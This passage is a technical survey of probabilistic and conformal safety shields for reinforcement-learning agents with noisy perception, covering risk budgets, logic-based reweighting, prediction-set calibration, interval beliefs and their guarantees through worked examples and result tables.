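Their counterexample has five states and can be pictured as a robot at a junction, where it goes left or right with equal probability. Each side has a sound bridge and a rotten one that always collapses, and the specification allows a risk of at most 0.5. A policy that takes the rotten bridge on only one side, whether left or right, has a risk of exactly 0.5, so it is safe. A policy that takes the rotten bridge on both sides has a risk of 1, so it is unsafe.

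Suppose the robot arrives on the left and chooses the rotten bridge. If the shield blocks this choice, it interferes with the safe policy that takes a rotten bridge only on the left. If the shield allows it, it must block the rotten bridge on the right, which interferes with the safe policy that takes a rotten bridge only on the right. The correct decision depends on what the robot would have done on the side it did not visit, which the shield cannot observe.

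For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some model has this conflict. The conflict disappears at a limit of zero, because a policy that risks a fall on one side is then unsafe whatever it does on the other.

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those paths. It adds up the extra risk taken on the actual path, weighted by the probability of reaching each point, and intervenes when the sum exceeds the slack in the specification. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it allows the rotten bridge on both sides. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It is always safe, but it blocks both rotten bridges at the junction.

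Between these extremes are what they call saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. One allows the rotten bridge only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Neither is more permissive than the other, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

Heck and colleagues' algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through the choices the agent has tried to make and adds each one if the shield as a whole stays safe. The order matters, since allowing the left bridge uses up the acceptable risk that the right one would have needed.

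An online version updates the shield between episodes while the agent runs. Updating it during an episode would be unsafe, because the shield would allow the rotten bridge on whichever side the robot arrived, in effect opening both sides.

The experiments compared these shields on small grids and on a power-management task in which the agent serves as many requests as it can before the battery runs out. The following results are for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. The percentages in brackets are the share of actions the shield allowed.

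| Task | Risk without a shield | Limit | Absolute shield | Additive relative shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Drone, 13 × 8 grid | 0.240 | 0.20 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Drone, 21 × 15 grid | 0.912 | 0.20 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

In the first two tasks, the additive relative shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. In the third, it stayed within the limit and was the most permissive, but its definition doesn't guarantee that. The online shield came close to the limit without exceeding it. It handled at least 700 decisions a second on every model, the largest of which has about 87,000 states.

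### Budgets declared in advance

A month later, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues presented a shield that they describe as sound, meaning that every policy it admits is safe, and optimal, meaning that it admits every safe policy. This can hold despite the impossibility result because the two papers define a shield and its permissiveness differently.

In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' design, which extends the one in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent carries a risk budget. Whenever it chooses an action, it also has to declare a budget v(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

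Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ≤ y, summed over all next states s′,

where y is the current budget. No budget may be smaller than the lowest risk the shield has calculated for that state.

At the junction, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before chance sends it left or right, it can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, since the average is 0.5 in both cases. If it assigns 1 to the left, it may take the rotten bridge when sent left but must take the sound one when sent right. It cannot assign 1 to both sides, because the average would be 1.

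The budgets limit the risk of reaching a bad state over the whole run. Reaching a bad state requires a budget of 1, and the expected budget never rises, so the probability of reaching one can't exceed the starting budget.

Heck and colleagues' shield uses only the path so far and the agent's current choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield uses budgets that show how much risk the agent has reserved for the other paths, which is the information missing in the counterexample. A policy that takes the rotten bridge on the left is admissible only if it also declares the matching budgets.

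The formal definition of optimality is also weaker than strong permissiveness. It requires only that for every safe policy, some admissible policy earns at least the same expected reward, up to a small error, so a shield can alter some safe policies and still be optimal. The approach makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn good budgets as well as good actions. In practice, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the budgets.

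Their shield is robust because the inequality above must hold for the worst transition probabilities within the intervals estimated from samples. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, the guarantee also holds in the real environment.

Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist, or that the probability of every existing transition is no lower than a known minimum. Under the second assumption, enough samples make it unlikely that a transition is missing from the model.

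The tests covered a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield built from the single most likely estimate of each probability often earned high rewards but broke the safety limit when samples were scarce. The robust shields met the limit throughout, and their rewards rose as the intervals narrowed. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the specification. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the evidence for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof.

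Both papers assume that the shield can observe everything in the state that affects safety. The belief could in principle replace the state, but there are infinitely many beliefs, and the shield would need a bound on the lowest achievable risk for each one it might encounter.

### Reweighting instead of blocking

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, drop the threshold altogether. Their shield changes the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the action is safe, the new policy is

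π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s).

The denominator P(safe | s) is the sum of π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) over all actions. It is the probability that the original policy acts safely, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A short logic program computes the safety probabilities. A neural network estimates the probability of relevant facts from the image, for example a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead. The program then applies rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9", so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.28. The shield can use the network's uncertainty without rounding it to "obstacle" or "no obstacle". It also needs only the rules that concern safety, not a full model of the environment.

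Suppose a robot at the crossing can either go or wait. Its policy chooses "go" 90 per cent of the time, and waiting is always safe. If "go" is only 50 per cent safe, the shield changes its probability to

0.9 · 0.5 / (0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 1) ≈ 0.82.

The robot still goes 82 per cent of the time. The probability of an unsafe action falls only from 45 to 41 per cent.

| Probability that "go" is safe | Share of "go" after reweighting | Belief threshold β = 0.99 |
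|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | allows |
| 0.50 | 82% | blocks |
| 0.10 | 47% | blocks |
| 0.02 | 15% | blocks |
| 0 | 0% | blocks |

The shield rules out an action completely only if its safety probability is exactly zero, and a network that never assigns complete certainty will never produce that value. In the fourth row, the network assigns a 98 per cent probability to the crossing being blocked, and the robot still goes 15 per cent of the time. If it decides again every second and the figures stay the same, it has an 81 per cent chance of driving off within ten seconds.

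The shield also has less effect when the original policy strongly favours one action. If the policy chooses "go" 99 per cent of the time and "go" is 50 per cent safe, the shielded robot still goes 98 per cent of the time. If the policy gives waiting zero probability, the shield has no effect. It also has no effect when all actions are equally dangerous, because the formula depends only on their relative safety probabilities.

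### Safer than what?

Yang and colleagues prove that in every state, the new policy is at least as safe as the policy it started from. To see why, let X be the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy. The average safety before reweighting is E[X], the expected value of X. Afterwards it is E[X²] / E[X], and the difference is

Var(X) / E[X],

where Var(X) is the variance of X. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls. It rises most when the policy mixes safe and dangerous actions. In the 50 per cent example, it rises from 0.55 to about 0.59.

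This guarantee compares the shielded policy with its own base policy, which changes during training. Because the agent learns from what happens after reweighting, its base policy may be less safe than a policy trained without a shield. Yang and colleagues note that these two policies are unlikely to be the same. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extends the method to several agents and states that it guarantees greater expected safety than the base policy, but not safety at each step.

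The comparison also relies on the shield's own estimates of safety. Suppose "go" is really 50 per cent safe and waiting is always safe, but the shield misses a hazard and rates "go" as 100 per cent safe and waiting as 90 per cent safe. If the policy originally chose "go" 90 per cent of the time, the shield raises that to 91 per cent. This makes the policy safer by the shield's estimates but slightly more dangerous in reality.

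Small changes in the policy or the safety estimates cause small changes in the formula's result, so the agent can learn by adjusting its network through the shield. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty that grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe. The penalty covers every action the policy might choose, so the agent learns about dangerous actions without trying them. It also discourages action probabilities so extreme that they outweigh the shield's correction.

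Yang and colleagues claim that training converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect. They base this on the policy gradient theorem, but for neural networks that theorem generally supports convergence only to a local optimum.

### How often reweighted policies fail

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three games. In Stars the agent collects stars while avoiding fixed fires, in Pacman the fires move, and in Car Racing the agent must stay off the grass. The agents received images and trained for 600,000 steps, with five runs per setting. The comparison included an agent without a shield and one whose shield rounds each sensor reading to yes or no and rejects unsafe actions.

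With noisy sensors, the reweighted agents committed 51 per cent fewer violations than the unshielded ones and 25 per cent fewer than those with the rejecting shield. They also earned 4.5 and 6.5 per cent more reward, respectively. The networks behind these sensors were more than 99 per cent accurate.

Even with perfect sensors, agents shielded by Yang and colleagues' method still committed about half as many violations as unshielded agents. The belief-support shields in Carr and colleagues' experiments allowed none, but they had a correct model of all possible transitions, which Yang and colleagues' method does not require.

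Car Racing shows how much the safety rules matter. The sensors detect nearby grass but do not account for the car's momentum, so by the time they detect it, it may be too late to steer away. Even with perfect sensor readings, the rejecting shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield. Yang and colleagues explain that when the safety information is incomplete, an agent has to be able to depart from it a little to learn.

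Longer lookahead improves safety, but computation time grows quickly because each extra step adds more cells and possible moves to evaluate. In Pacman, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced normalised violations from 0.82 to 0.65, and looking three steps ahead reduced them to 0.57. Evaluating the program took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four, so Yang and colleagues did not train agents with a four-step lookahead.

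### Rating several steps at once

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this growth by rating whole manoeuvres. An option is a behaviour that lasts for several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". Its safety is the expected value of

P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · … · P(safe | s_k, a_k),

with one factor for each step until the option ends. The shield then reweights the agent's choice of options by the same formula as before.

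The agent learns these values from experience and needs no model of the transitions. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards

P(safe | s, a) · [e + (1 − e) · V(s′)],

where e is the probability that the option ends in the new state s′, and V(s′) is the current estimate for continuing from there. For example, if the present step is 95 per cent safe and the rest of the option, which is certain to continue, is 90 per cent safe, the target is 0.855. Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, exact updates of this kind reach the correct values after at most N rounds, whatever the initial estimates.

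Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities assumes that the risks at different steps are independent once the path is known. If ten steps are each 90 per cent safe, this gives a 35 per cent chance that the whole path is safe. But if all the doubt comes from one object that is either dangerous throughout or harmless throughout, the true chance is 90 per cent, so the shield is more cautious than necessary.

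The experiments used LogiCity, a simulated town in which an agent has to reach a goal without driving into pedestrians. On one map, the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 instead of making the one it had chosen, so it could not always brake in time. Agents that learned the option values while driving committed 75 per cent fewer violations than agents with the one-step shield, and agents that had learned the values beforehand committed 98 per cent fewer. Learning the values beforehand requires driving data, and the finished estimates cannot protect the agent that collects this data.

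On a larger map, where the safe route was a long detour, agents with the one-step shield rarely violated the rules but never learned to reach the goal. Agents with option shields learned to reach it, and the version trained beforehand had almost no violations.

Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. If a fallible label missed a hazard, the updates would include a high safety probability in its place. Because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, the error would also spread to earlier states from which the same option leads to the hazard.

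## Can prediction sets with a known error rate make up for wrong labels?

Conformal prediction turns a network's single label into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A shield can then allow only the actions that are safe for every label in the set. This works with any network and needs no perception model. However, the 95 per cent is an average over images like those in the calibration data, and a shield changes which images the agent sees, so the guarantee may not hold once the shield is in use.

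### How to build a prediction set

The method needs labelled images that were not used to train the network. Suppose a designer has 999 such images of crossings and accepts an error rate α of 5 per cent.

1. The designer scores each image by how badly the network did on it. A common score is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true state. If the crossing is blocked and the network gives "blocked" a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3.
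2. The designer sorts the n scores and takes the k-th smallest as a threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 950th score. Say it is 0.8.
3. For each new image, the set contains every state whose score would not exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, these are the states to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2.

If the network gives "clear" a probability of 0.9 and "blocked" 0.1, the set is {clear}. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the set is {clear, blocked}.

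The guarantee follows from a counting argument. The new image has a score too, although nobody knows it because nobody knows the true state. If the 1,000 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is among the 950 smallest with a probability of 95 per cent, and in that case the true state is in the set. In general,

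Pr(true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds regardless of the network's accuracy, but a poor network produces larger, less useful prediction sets. Independent images from the same source are always exchangeable.

Stricter error rates require more calibration images, with a minimum of 19 for 5 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 199 for 0.5 per cent. With fewer images, k is larger than n, so there is no threshold and the set has to contain every state.

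The probability also averages over the choice of calibration images, so an unlucky selection can give a lower coverage. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, correct for this by replacing α with

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted probability of an unlucky selection. With 999 images and δ = 0.05, the designer has to aim for an error rate of about 1.1 per cent to be confident of 5 per cent. For an error rate of 1 per cent, this formula requires about 15,000 images.

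### The conformal shield

Scarbro and colleagues combine these sets with a full-observation shield to build a conformal shield. It allows an action only if the full-observation shield allows it in every state of the prediction set. When the network assigns a 70 per cent probability to the crossing being clear, a shield that relies on the most likely label lets the robot go, but the conformal shield receives {clear, blocked} and makes it wait.

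Fifteen states already have 32,767 non-empty sets, but the shield can work out its answer at run time for only the sets that occur.

Unlike a belief-support shield, this one builds each set from the current image alone, so it cannot rule out a state that the robot's earlier moves have made impossible. It also checks each state separately, so, like the belief-threshold shield, it would leave a robot stuck in the room with the two identical doors. A prediction set can also be empty, if no state's score passes the threshold. Every action is then allowed because the set contains no state that forbids it, so the designer has to treat an empty set as a reason to stop.

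Scarbro and colleagues want the shield to satisfy a per-step guarantee they call local safety. With probability at least 1 − α, every action the shield allows should have a risk of at most λ. The risk is again calculated on the assumption that the agent sees the true state from the next step on.

If the coverage holds, the proof takes one line. When the prediction set contains the true state, any action that the conformal shield allows is one that the full-observation shield would also allow in that state. The hard part is showing that the coverage holds for the images that a shielded agent receives.

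### How 95 per cent coverage can miss one blocked crossing in six

Even on the right images, the guarantee holds only on average over all states. In the crossing example, 30 per cent of crossings are blocked. Suppose the network has high confidence at clear crossings, and the worst 5 per cent of its scores all come from blocked ones. In 1,000 arrivals, the sets contain the true state at all 700 clear crossings and at 250 of the 300 blocked ones. Overall coverage is exactly 95 per cent, but the sets miss the true state at one in six blocked crossings.

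Conformal prediction uses one threshold for all states, so the errors concentrate in the states that are hardest for the network to classify, which may well be the dangerous ones. A 95 per cent target is also easy to meet here. The fallible classifier from the original example is right 95.9 per cent of the time, so its single labels, treated as sets of one, already meet the target, and they miss only one blocked crossing in 50.

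The share of "go" decisions that are mistaken can also exceed 5 per cent, because the guarantee averages over every image, including those where the robot waits. If the set is {clear} at all 700 clear crossings and at the 50 missed ones, the robot goes 750 times and collides on 50 of them, or 6.7 per cent.

A standard remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each state, using only calibration images of that state. The prediction set then contains "blocked" for at least 95 per cent of blocked crossings, however common they are. This method needs enough calibration images of every state, and a "go" is still less reliable where blockages are common.

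### How a shield shifts its own data

Scarbro and colleagues say that their local guarantee would follow easily if the calibration data came from the same distribution as the images in operation, but the two distributions differ. In their formal setting, the first calibration data come from an unshielded agent that picks its actions at random. A shielded agent takes other actions, so it visits the states in different proportions, and its images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. The guarantee is also meant to hold for the least safe policy that the shield permits, which might steer towards the positions where the network makes errors. The paper's abstract presents local safety as a result of the construction, but its main text leaves the proof to future work.

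At the crossing, the shield causes such a shift by making the robot wait. Suppose the calibration data contain one image per arrival, blockages last a long time, and each new image of a blocked crossing has an independent one-in-six chance of producing {clear}. The robot takes one image at a clear crossing and an average of six at a blocked one before it goes. The share of images showing a blocked crossing rises from 30 to 72 per cent, and coverage falls from 95 to 88 per cent, although the network and the crossings have not changed.

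The next table shows how the guarantee depends on the mix of images when the sets miss one in six blocked crossings and are always {clear} at clear crossings.

| Images that show a blocked crossing | Sets that contain the true state | "Go" decisions that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 1.8% |
| 30% (calibration) | 95% | 6.7% |
| 72% (robot waits) | 88% | 30% |
| 90% | 85% | 60% |

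The one-in-six miss rate is the same in every row. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new policy changes how often the agent visits each state, but not the probability of each network output in a given state. Separate thresholds for each state would therefore remain valid under a new policy, as long as each state keeps producing the same kinds of images. A change in the weather or the camera could still invalidate the thresholds.

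If the designer knows how the mix will change, weighted conformal methods can correct for it. They give more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that will be more common in operation. For the waiting robot, each blocked crossing would count 2.4 times and each clear one 0.4 times. But these weights depend on how long the robot waits, which depends on the prediction sets, which depend on the weights. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the quantities such methods need are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has limited their practical use.

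Scarbro and colleagues instead propose building prediction sets from the initial data, letting the shielded agent collect new data in simulation, recalibrating, and repeating. They have not shown that this leads to the local guarantee, or whether a conformal shield can limit the risk over a whole run.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

The paper has no proof for the shield, so the evidence comes from its taxiway example, in which an aircraft has to follow the centreline. A small wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft in a simulator. Scarbro and colleagues placed the robot at random positions and saved 5,500 images. They used 60 per cent of the images to train the network, 10 per cent for validation, 15 per cent for calibration and 15 per cent for testing.

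The network has to identify which of 15 states the aircraft is in, where each state combines one of five distances from the centreline with one of three headings. At each step, the agent commands the aircraft to go straight, left or right. The aircraft follows the command with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes one of the other two moves. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

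The full-observation shield looked five steps ahead, with a risk threshold λ of 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1. The prediction sets had a coverage target of 95, 99 or 99.5 per cent. For each of the nine combinations, Scarbro and colleagues examined three policies for choosing among the allowed actions: always the worst, one at random, and always the safest.

They calculated the chance of each outcome from a model instead of estimating it from trial runs. To build the model, they counted how often each true state produced each prediction set in the test images. They then used a model checker, a program that computes probabilities from a model, to find the chances of failing, getting stuck and succeeding for runs of 1 to 30 steps. The baseline, which used the network's single labels with the full-observation shield, could never get stuck because that shield allowed at least one action in every state.

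| Change | Failed runs | Stuck runs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher coverage target | fewer | more |
| Stricter λ at 95% coverage | fewer | slightly more |
| Stricter λ at higher coverage | fewer | more |

With 95 per cent coverage, the conformal shield succeeded more often than the baseline. At higher targets it succeeded less often, because its prediction sets were so large that it frequently ran out of allowed actions. Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with interval methods and found a similar tradeoff, in which fewer failures came with more stuck runs.

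Failures drop partly because a run ends when the aircraft gets stuck, after which it can no longer fail. A shield that soon blocks every action therefore has a low failure rate without making good decisions. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another reading as one fallback, but this brings back the risk that the agent keeps taking readings until a wrong prediction set allows an unsafe action.

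The results at the strictest settings also rest on little data. The test set has 825 images, so at 99.5 per cent coverage the prediction sets would miss the true state for only about four of them. The calibration set is the same size, with an average of 55 images per state. That is enough to calculate a separate threshold for each state at 95 per cent coverage, but not at 99 per cent.

Because the model uses separate frequencies for each state, it accounts for the shielded aircraft visiting the states in different proportions. But it draws a set independently at every step, so it leaves out errors that persist, such as those caused by glare.

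### One error bound for a whole run

Even if the coverage held at every step, the errors would add up. With 99.5 per cent coverage, the chance that at least one of 30 sets misses the true state could be as high as 15 per cent. With 95 per cent coverage, adding up the error rates gives no useful limit. Even with perfect perception, the whole-run bound for λ = 0.1 permits a 96 per cent risk over 30 steps.

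*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, August 2026) presents a filter that avoids this accumulation by treating an entire run as one calibration example. The paper considers systems with continuous positions and velocities, where an estimator program infers the state from noisy measurements. Each calibration run's score is the largest distance between the true and estimated states at any sampling time. The same quantile rule then gives a radius q, and with probability at least 1 − α, the error in a new run stays within q at all sampling times.

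The filter keeps the estimated state far enough from danger that every true state within this radius is safe. For obstacles, this means enlarging each one by the radius. Before the run, an algorithm computes the estimated states from which the system can stay safe. During the run, the filter picks the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed.

Their theorem gives a whole-run guarantee. Suppose the true state is safe at the start, the estimated state starts in the certified region, and the filter applies an allowed command at all times. Then

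Pr(the true state stays safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof shows that a safe estimate implies a safe true state when the error is within the radius, and that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction α of runs. Longer runs have more chances of a large error, so they may require a larger radius, but they do not weaken the bound.

The theorem has seven assumptions. The system, the estimator and the enlarged safety margin must all behave smoothly, and the measurement noise must have a known limit. The designer must also know how fast the estimation error can grow between measurements and how strongly it can disturb the estimator. The calibration runs must be exchangeable with the future run. Measuring the scores requires the true state, so the method works only for systems where the designer can record that state during calibration.

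Like ordinary coverage, the bound holds only on average, here over runs. Jahanshahi and Chen note that it does not hold separately for each state or trajectory. If 5 per cent of runs take place in fog and all of them fail, the guarantee can still hold at α = 0.05.

The test of the filter used a simulated vehicle that steers between round obstacles for five seconds, with 500 calibration runs and α = 0.05. The radius was 0.0742, which enlarges an obstacle's radius from 2 to about 2.07. The vehicle stayed safe in more than 95 per cent of runs.

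The example also shows how much depends on the assumptions. The paper assumes the error grows by at most 0.0146 per second, but by its own equations, measurement noise alone can change the error at up to 0.28 per second. The assumption is therefore false as stated, though this matters little in practice because measurements are only 0.02 seconds apart. Steady wind would be a bigger problem. The simulated disturbances varied at random and largely cancelled out, but a constant push at the edge of the permitted range would put the velocity estimate off by 0.5 after five seconds, nearly seven times the radius, because this estimator never uses measurements to correct the velocity.

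### Does the calibration survive the new policy?

The radius determines how the filter steers, and the steering can change the estimation errors used to calculate the radius. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore collect their calibration runs with the filter switched on and recalibrate until the radius stops changing. Their assumption covers only future runs that use the same controller and filter as the calibration runs.

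Their example doesn't test whether this procedure works. The vehicle and its estimator receive the same command, so the command cancels out of the estimation error and no filter could change the scores. With a camera, the error usually depends on where the vehicle goes. A designer could fix the radius, collect new runs under the filter that uses it, and check that the radius calculated from those runs is no larger. The designer would have to start again whenever the agent learned a new policy.

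Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example of what can happen without recalibration. They calibrate the error of a model of the system instead of an estimate of its state, but the same circularity arises. The system has to keep a quantity x at or above zero. The model assumes that a positive command raises x, but such a command actually lowers x. During calibration, the controller always gives the same small negative command, which raises x, so every run is safe.

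The filter then uses the calibrated error as its safety margin. To keep x well above zero, it gives a large positive command, which drives x below zero in every run. The larger command also causes larger model errors than any in the calibration data, so the margin, which should cover the error in 90 per cent of runs, covers it in none.

The repair adds an allowance for the change of policy. If q is the error quantile under the current policy and M is the most the next policy could increase the error in any run, the next margin must be at least q + M. M depends on how far the new margin changes the policy, so the algorithm must solve for both together. Suppose the error changes by at most a fifth of any change in the margin. If the current margin is 1 and q is 1.2, the next margin must be at least 1.25, because the increase of 0.25 could add 0.05 to the error.

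With this allowance, the filter keeps each new run safe with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data. But the designer must know how sensitive the real system is to policy changes, and the theoretical upper bound on this sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of the run. The proof that the margins converge also requires the error to change by less than a third as much as the margin.

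*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same kind of allowance for agents that move among others, and notes that every policy update breaks exchangeability. Other agents can add to the shift by reacting to the filter. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how adopting a calibrated safety margin in a controller changes the behaviour of the agents around it, so the predictions behind the margin no longer match how they act. For instance, if a car leaves larger gaps, other drivers may start to cut in.

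This kind of allowance is harder to justify for a network that labels images. It is valid only if a small change in policy causes a small change in the error, but a label can flip from "blocked" to "clear" when the robot moves a few centimetres.

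## Can measured error rates give a guarantee for the whole run?

Measured error rates can give a lower bound on the probability that a whole run is safe, but the bound weakens with every step. Scarbro and Mangal derive such a bound for a shield that uses the network's error rates in each true state. Unlike conformal coverage, these rates stay valid when the shield changes which states the agent visits. The shield turns error counts into intervals and allows an action only if its probability of being safe is high enough under every error rate in those intervals.

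### Counting errors in each state

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. They divided heading into three classes and obtained the following counts from 11,108 labelled images.

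| True heading | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues used such counts to calculate the probability that an aircraft with a given controller leaves the taxiway. They would have to repeat the calculation for a new controller, whereas a shield has to work with whatever policy the agent learns.

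A shield that copied the zero in the second row into its model would rule out the true heading the first time the corresponding output occurred.

Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid this by including every error rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. The lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have that probability. If a classifier misses none of 100 blocked crossings, the upper end p satisfies

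(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p ≈ 0.036. The classifier could therefore still miss 3.6 per cent of blocked crossings. For the zero in the table, which rests on 2,101 images, the upper end is 0.18 per cent.

Scarbro and Mangal chose these intervals because they reach the stated confidence for every sample size and every true rate. Wilson intervals are a common and narrower alternative, but their actual confidence can drop below the stated level when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1.

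The intervals can change the shield's decision. Suppose a designer tests the crossing classifier on 1,000 clear and 1,000 blocked crossings, and it outputs "clear" for 95 per cent of the clear ones and 2 per cent of the blocked ones. The intervals are 93.5 to 96.3 per cent and 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. With 30 per cent of crossings blocked, the probability that the way is clear after one "clear" output lies between 98.6 and 99.5 per cent. A shield with β = 0.99 that used the measured rates would calculate 99.1 per cent and let the robot go. The interval shield makes the robot wait for a second "clear", which raises the lower limit to 99.95 per cent.

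### Making all the intervals hold at once

The guarantee requires every interval to contain its true rate. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses its true rate is at most the sum of the individual miss probabilities, even if the misses depend on each other. To keep the overall probability to at most 5 per cent, a designer can divide 0.05 by the number of intervals and use the result as the miss probability for each one.

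Requiring all the intervals to hold at once makes each one wider. Scarbro and Mangal's TaxiNet model has 16 states and 16 possible outputs, which gives 256 intervals. For 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, each needs a confidence of 99.98 per cent. With no misses in 100 images of a state, the upper bound on the miss rate is then 8.8 per cent instead of 3.6. Lowering it to 3.6 per cent takes about 250 images of that state without a miss.

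The benchmark experiments use a significance level of 0.05. The overall confidence is 95 per cent only if 0.05 is the total for all 256 intervals. If it applies to each interval, the failure probabilities add up to 12.8, which is above 1, so the union bound gives no guarantee.

### A set of beliefs instead of one

An interval POMDP gives each observation probability O(z | s) a lower and an upper limit instead of an exact value. The probabilities can take any values within these limits, as long as they add up to one for each state. Different values lead to different beliefs after the same actions and observations, so the shield has to consider a set of beliefs.

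As with a single belief, φ(a, b) is the probability under belief b that the full-observation shield Ω would allow action a. The ideal interval shield allows a only if φ(a, b) ≥ β for every belief b in the set.

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states, which can stand for a clear and a blocked crossing. The crossing does not change while the robot waits. The robot starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the crossing is clear, and the classifier has the following limits.

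| True state | Output "clear" | Output "blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Blocked | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The probabilities in each row must add up to one, which tightens the limits. At a clear crossing, the probability of "blocked" is between 0.10 and 0.30, so the probability of "clear" must be between 0.70 and 0.90. At a blocked crossing, the probability of "clear" must be between 0.20 and 0.40.

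The classifier now outputs "clear". If b is the old probability that the crossing is clear, and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of this output at a clear and a blocked crossing, the new probability is

b · w₁ / (b · w₁ + (1 − b) · w₂).

This rises with b and w₁ and falls with w₂. The lowest value therefore comes from b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4:

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538.

The highest comes from b = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2:

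0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871.

If "go" is safe only at a clear crossing, the shield gives it a score of 7/13 (about 0.538), so a threshold of 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate a probability of 0.727 and allow it.

### Why the exact set is too hard to compute

One can find the extremes by inspection when there are two states, but the exact set of beliefs quickly becomes unmanageable with more. The agent's move causes no difficulty because it changes beliefs linearly, so a convex set stays convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and a convex set with finitely many corners is easy to store.

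The difficulty comes from the observation update, which multiplies each state's probability by a different uncertain rate and then divides by the total. The resulting set of beliefs may not be convex, and its extreme points can come from any combination of the rates' lower and upper limits. With 16 states, one belief can branch into as many as 65,536 combinations after one observation and more than four billion after two.

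The shield therefore keeps a belief envelope, a simpler set that contains every belief in the exact set. An action that scores at least β throughout the envelope also does so throughout the exact set, so using the envelope can only make the shield more cautious.

It allows the error rates to vary within their intervals from step to step, although the true rates may be constant. This makes the shield somewhat more cautious but lets it update the previous envelope without reprocessing the entire history.

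### Three steps that make the update linear

Let y_s be the probability of state s after the move but before the observation, and let w_s be the probability that s produces the observation. The new belief in s is

b′(s) = y_s · w_s / Σ y_r · w_r, summed over all states r.

Both y_s and w_s are uncertain. The aim is to find the limits of b′(s) with linear programs, which maximise or minimise a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard solvers handle these efficiently, but a linear program cannot include products of unknowns or division by an unknown total.

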